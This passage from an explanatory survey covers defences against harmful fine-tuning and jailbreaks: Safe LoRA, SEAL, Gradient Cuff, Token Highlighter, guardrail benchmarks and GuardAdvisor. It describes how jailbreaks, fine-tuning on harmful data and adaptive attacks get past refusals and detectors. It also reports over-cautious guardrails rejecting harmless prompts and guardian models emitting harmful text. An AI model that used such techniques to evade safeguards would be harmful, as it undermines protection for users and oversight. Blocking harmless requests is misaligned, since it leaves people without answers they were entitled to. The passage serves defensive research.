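The formula for C also has a problem when V is square and has an inverse, because C is then the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues also give a faster version, V·Vᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This version rescales the update, favouring the directions that alignment changed most, so it is not a true projection. It took 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2 and often gave better results.

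The team tested Safe LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally failed to refuse 3.0% of harmful requests. Usefulness in the table is a quality score from 1 to 10, except for summaries, which are scored by their overlap with a reference summary.

| Training data | Not refused: LoRA | Not refused: Safe LoRA | Usefulness: LoRA | Usefulness: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
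| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

In the first row, the team corrected every layer, and the result almost exactly matches the original model, which had a quality score of 6.31, so Safe LoRA may simply have undone most of the training. The summaries are a better test because the original model scored only 34% on them. There, correcting about 11% of the layers kept nearly all of the skill gained in training and removed most of the harm.

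Mixing in safety examples worked almost as well on the summaries, where the model failed to refuse 10.3% of harmful requests and scored 50.2%. It did little on Alpaca, where the model failed to refuse 80%, but the team had added only ten safety examples to some 50,000 ordinary ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was harder to protect. Safe LoRA had to correct about 35% of its layers, and adding safety examples left it slightly safer. Hsu and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about Safe LoRA might get around it.

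### Independent tests of Safe LoRA

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also ran Safe LoRA on the tasks from their Canadian study of benign fine-tuning, which chose models by their accuracy. The table compares the most accurate model from each method on two of these tasks. Harm is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful.

| Task and model | Accuracy: LoRA → Safe LoRA | Harm: LoRA → Safe LoRA |
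|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 → 32.7 | 11.2 → 7.2 |
| School maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 → 67.8 | 6.9 → 3.2 |
| School maths, Qwen3-4B | 72.8 → 79.1 | 8.5 → 6.9 |
| School maths, Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 81.6 | 7.0 → 5.9 |
| Science reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B | 55.4 → 47.4 | 10.8 → 8.3 |
| Science reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 → 69.9 | 3.6 → 6.7 |
| Science reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 75.3 → 76.8 | 14.2 → 8.3 |
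| Science reasoning, Qwen3-8B | 77.7 → 75.9 | 5.7 → 9.7 |

Safe LoRA usually made the Llama models safer but somewhat less accurate. The Qwen models became both safer and more accurate on school maths, but the larger Qwen and Llama models became less safe and less accurate on science reasoning. A customer could instead choose the safest version. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, that version gave harmful answers only 2.5% of the time, but its accuracy rose only from 45.9% to 49.7%, about a sixth of the improvement with LoRA.

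Safe LoRA relies on the idea that the change alignment makes to a model's weights identifies a region devoted to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned each model separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the main directions of the alignment change. Both kinds of training were more effective with these directions than with random ones.

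The group then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed those same directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They concluded that any change along the main alignment directions has a large effect on behaviour in general. The harmful update also overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment change. If safety had its own region, one would expect the harmful update and the alignment change to overlap strongly, since they push safety in opposite directions.

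These experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues cast doubt on the reason given for Safe LoRA's success and help to explain why it reduces accuracy on some tasks. A method that limits how far fine-tuning can change a model will often reduce both harm and learning, whether or not it has found anything specific to safety. The results don't show that Safe LoRA never works, since the experiments didn't include it and it clearly worked on the summaries. *AsFT* (2025), which builds on the safety basin and steers each training step towards the alignment direction, relies on a premise similar to Safe LoRA's.

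### Choosing what the model learns from

Another approach is to control the training data, which requires no assumption about which model parameters make it safe. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each example in a customer's dataset an adjustable weight. It trains two copies of the model, one on the customer's data alone and one on that data plus known safe examples. If the copy trained on both fits a customer's example worse than the other copy does, that example probably conflicts with the safe ones, and the method lowers its weight. The provider then fine-tunes the real model on only the highest-ranked examples.

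In comparisons of answer quality, models trained on data selected by SEAL had a win rate 8.5% higher than models trained on randomly selected data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 9.7% higher for Merlinite-7B. A smaller model can rank the data for a larger one, which reduces the computation needed. SEAL suits large datasets with some bad examples. It offers less protection when the whole dataset is harmful, because it always keeps the top-ranked share.

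*Shape it Up!* (2025), by Peng, Chen and colleagues, adjusts training within each example. Keeping or dropping a whole answer is crude, because an answer may begin with a sensible warning and then give dangerous instructions. Their method runs a safety classifier on the answer as it unfolds to score each token. Training then reinforces the safe parts and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the unsafe parts. They reported large gains in safety across several model families and types of attack, without a loss of ability on the intended tasks. But the method depends on the classifier, so harmful text that it misses can still make the model less safe.

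### Is the trade-off necessary?

Chen and colleagues begin their theoretical paper with researchers' observation that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety". In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) disputed this for harmless data and blamed the loss of safety on poor training settings. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of training steps, they cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% while keeping the models useful. Averaging the weights during training, which smooths out abrupt changes, also helped preserve safety.

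Fine-tuning does not always weaken safety much. In one of Chen's own papers, Hsu and colleagues left out results for Llama-3 on Alpaca because, at a suitable learning rate, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose by only about three percentage points. A higher rate removed the refusals but damaged the model so much that an ordinary customer would have no reason to use it. In an even clearer exception, from the Canadian study, ordinary LoRA training on school maths raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 percentage points and also made it much safer.

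Fine-tuning can weaken safety even with good settings. One of the Llama models that Guo and colleagues trained with LoRA kept its general knowledge but lost much of its safety. Still, the evidence suggests that a model doesn't have to trade safety for learning the task when the data is harmless. When the data is harmful, better settings cannot remove the conflict between the two, because the task is to comply with harmful requests.

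## Gradient Cuff and the detection of jailbreak prompts

Even if a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning, a jailbreak prompt can get past those refusals. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) proposes a detector that rejects jailbreak prompts before the model answers them. Xiaomeng Hu and Tsung-Yi Ho work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and the team presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

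The method relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. The team defines the refusal loss of a prompt x as the probability that the model does not refuse it:

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of a refusal. The name is slightly confusing, because a high refusal loss means that the model usually answers. Nobody can observe p(x) directly, so the detector samples N answers and uses the estimate

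f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

The detector recognises refusals by keyword matching.

Malicious prompts tended to have a lower refusal loss than harmless ones, and their loss changed more sharply when the team slightly altered the prompt's embedding, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. A request for a poem still gets a poem after such a change, but jailbreaks seem to depend on more exact wording, and a small change often makes the model refuse again.

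### The two steps, with numbers

Step one rejects a prompt if f(x) is below 0.5. Suppose the model refuses three times in ten. The loss is then 0.7, so the prompt goes on to step two, which estimates how steeply the loss changes. Keyword matching has no gradient to compute, so the detector estimates one from outputs alone, as ZOO did for image classifiers. It adds the same small random vector to the embedding of every token, samples ten more answers, and does this for P = 10 random directions:

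g(x) = (1/P) Σᵢ {[f(x + μ·uᵢ) − f(x)] / μ} · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a random direction and μ = 0.02 is the size of the nudge. (The published formula leaves out 1/P, but the values the team reports are consistent with an average.) If the nudge makes the model refuse four times in ten instead of three, f falls by 0.1 and the fraction in the formula is −0.1/0.02 = −5. The detector rejects the prompt if the norm (length) of g(x) exceeds a threshold.

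In the models the team tested, each uᵢ has 4,096 entries and a length of about 64. One extra refusal in every direction therefore gives a norm of about 100, and two give about 200. The thresholds were 131 for Vicuna and 429 for Llama-2, so exceeding them would take two extra refusals per direction on Vicuna and five on Llama-2.

Chance also affects the norm. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, random differences between samples of ten would produce a norm of roughly 150 even if the nudges had no effect. On Vicuna, step two probably catches some prompts only because the model answers them inconsistently. Catching them may still be useful, since a model rarely refuses a harmless prompt at all.

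The team set the threshold so that both steps together would reject at most 5% of harmless prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For example, if step one rejected 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, step two could reject up to 40 more.

### Results on two 2023 models

The team turned 100 harmful instructions into jailbreaks with six methods, including automated rewriting, translation and encoding. They also set aside 100 harmless prompts to measure false positives. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused on the two 7-billion-parameter models.

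| Defence | Llama-2: malicious | Llama-2: harmless | Vicuna: malicious | Vicuna: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 88.3 | 2.2 | 74.3 | 3.4 |
| Gradient Cuff, step one only | 69.8 | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 73.2 | 5.2 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 76.3 | 0.4 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| Erase-Check | 86.5 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76.0 | 4.0 | 77.3 | 4.0 |

The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. SmoothLLM scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. Erase-Check uses the model to check whether the prompt, or any version with parts removed, is harmful, and it rejects nearly everything. Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect harmful prompts, did slightly better than Gradient Cuff on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff needs no training, but its detection rate on Vicuna ranged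 from 49.2% to 100%, depending on the attack.

These rates include prompts that got past the detector but that the model then refused. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the jailbreaks with no defence. Step one raised this to only 29.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from step two.

Gradient Cuff relies on keyword matching to detect jailbreaks, and the evaluation used keyword matching to score it, so Hu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other judges. Gradient Cuff cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 76.7% to 25.7% when judged by keywords, from 46.4% to 13.0% when judged by GPT-4, and from 42.5% to 11.7% when judged by Llama Guard 2. The measured rates differ widely between judges, but all fell by about two thirds or more. On Llama-2, however, SmoothLLM scored slightly better than Gradient Cuff with both GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2 as judges.

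The false positive rates are less certain, because 2.2% of 100 prompts is about two prompts. A fairly ordinary change in the kind of harmless requests tested could shift the rate a lot.

### What the detector costs

The full check needs 10 × (10 + 1) = 110 generated answers. The team ran them in parallel, which kept the time for one Llama-2 query to 11.2 times the original 0.42 seconds. On Vicuna, the defence raised the average time from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and peak memory from 26 to 42 gigabytes. A prompt rejected at step one needs only ten answers, but these are mainly malicious prompts, so nearly every honest user has to wait for the full check.

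A provider with a smaller budget should probably use fewer samples per direction rather than fewer directions. When the team raised the number of generated answers from 10 to 40, adding directions improved detection by 13.7 percentage points, while adding samples per direction improved it by 2.6.

Gradient Cuff also makes models less useful. On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama-2 scored 37.8% with Gradient Cuff, 41.1% with the perplexity filter and 27.1% with SmoothLLM. Vicuna scored 46.2%, 48.7% and 30.3% with the same defenses. Gradient Cuff did not affect accuracy on the questions it let through, so the loss comes from questions it wrongly rejected.

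Only someone with access to the model's embeddings can run Gradient Cuff. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say in *SoK*, their survey of jailbreak defences, that this requirement limits where such methods apply. The developer of a closed model could use Gradient Cuff, but a business that uses the model through an online service could not.

The team also ran small tests on two models from other families, Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B. Against encoded prompts, Gradient Cuff raised the refusal rate from 1% to 66% on Gemma and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2. Against jailbreaks made for Vicuna, the perplexity filter did better on both models and needs much less computation. No independent test of Gradient Cuff on newer models is known, so there is little reason to assume that the 2024 figures hold for current ones.

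### Token Highlighter

The same team soon developed a cheaper method. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, started from the observation that successful jailbreaks often get a model to begin with an agreeable phrase. This fits Xiangyu Qi's argument that alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The method calculates an "affirmation loss",

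−log p("Sure, I'd like to help you with this." | x)

and measures how strongly each token in the prompt influences it, using the norm of the gradient for that token. It then takes the most influential quarter of the tokens and shrinks their embeddings, to 30% of their size on Vicuna and 50% on Llama-2. The model answers the altered prompt. All this takes one extra pass through the model in each direction, instead of up to 110 generated answers.

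On Vicuna, Token Highlighter cut the average success rate of six attacks from 73.0% to 14.2%, while Gradient Cuff cut it to 24.3%. Two of the six attacks differed from those in the earlier paper, and success was judged using Llama Guard 2. On Llama-2, every defence brought the rate close to zero. Chen later called Token Highlighter the most economical of the methods he compared.

Unlike Gradient Cuff, it alters harmless prompts as well as malicious ones, so the amount of shrinking matters. The team measured this on Vicuna with a safety reminder added to the system prompt. When the chosen embeddings were shrunk to 50%, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 65.3% of the time. At 30%, attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time, but the preference rate fell to 53.6%. At 20%, the preference rate fell to 32.8% with almost no further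 gain in safety.

The method can also highlight the words that mattered, so a developer can see them. In one kind of jailbreak, which adds a string of odd characters to a request, all the highlighted tokens were in that string. But the method also highlighted words such as "How" and "Please", or punctuation, in harmless questions. A highlighted word is therefore only weak evidence of a jailbreak, though it can help someone who already suspects one.

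### Guardrail benchmarks

Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter are guardrails, defences that check or control a model's inputs and outputs without retraining it. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an IBM team that included Chen (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) compared 15 guardrails on a wide range of datasets, but did not include Gradient Cuff in the comparison.

Zizzo and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to classify prompts as malicious or harmless. On datasets it had not trained on, it caught 91.0% of 376 malicious prompts, compared with 49.7% for Llama Guard 2, a far larger model. IBM's Granite Guardian caught 94.4% but raised more false alarms than DeBERTa. Zizzo and colleagues concluded that either simple classifiers are competitive or the public datasets are too narrow to show the advantages of defences that need more compute.

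DeBERTa wrongly flagged only about 3% of the 10,327 harmless prompts, but because attacks were rare, these false alarms made up almost half of everything it flagged. SmoothLLM wrongly flagged about 19%, compared with 0.4% or less in the Gradient Cuff tests. The two teams used different models and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any false positive rate measured on 100 harmless prompts.

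In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardian models, which are language models trained to act as guardrails. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. A leak may explain part of the drop, but the two sets also differed in content. The public set contained hundreds of ordinary, harmless conversations, while 135 of the new prompts were attacks, many disguised as business or research requests. Accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat even without a leak.

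A version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 percentage points on the new prompts, but it was one of two guardian models that sometimes generated harmful content instead of labelling the prompt.

### Advice instead of refusal

Most guardrails block whatever they flag, so each false alarm leaves a user without an answer. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), including Chen, instead used a guardian model, GuardAdvisor, that labels the prompt and writes a short explanation of any concern. The system adds this explanation to the prompt, and the main model then responds under its own rules. For example, a guardian that blocks all sexual content might reject a factual question about reproductive health, whereas an advisor can point out the educational context.

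GuardAdvisor correctly classified 95.1% of harmless prompts and 86.0% of harmful ones. Granite Guardian's figures were 92.1% and 89.1%, so the two averages were almost the same. After it was first trained to imitate example labels and explanations, GuardAdvisor recognised 97.8% of harmful prompts but only 69.0% of harmless ones. Further training with rewards, on more varied and better balanced data, corrected most of this excess caution but lowered the detection of harmful prompts by about 12 percentage points.

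The advice improved GPT-4o-mini's answers to prompts with typos and other noise. A judge preferred the advised answer 63.1% of the time and the original 34.3%. For prompts that test honesty about a model's limits, the judge preferred the advised answer 68.8% of the time and the original 28.0%. Both kinds of prompts are harmless, though. For sensitive requests, Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with only two cases, too few to establish how often a warning would stop a model from obeying a jailbreak. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the approach adds only about 3% to the average response time.

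### Adaptive attacks

These detection rates depend on what the attacker knows. Hu and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, on both Vicuna and Llama-2. One of them reduced Gradient Cuff's detection rate on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five tests, including all three on Llama-2, the rate changed by about five percentage points at most.

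Adaptive attacks weakened Token Highlighter less, raising the attack success rate by up to 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on Llama-2, according to Hu and colleagues. In both papers, the same people built the defence and the attacks, so an outsider's attacks might be more effective.

Research from 2025 and 2026 treats this as a general weakness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that existing defences either are vulnerable to adaptive attacks or need extra models that require a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues still list adaptive misuse as an unsolved problem.
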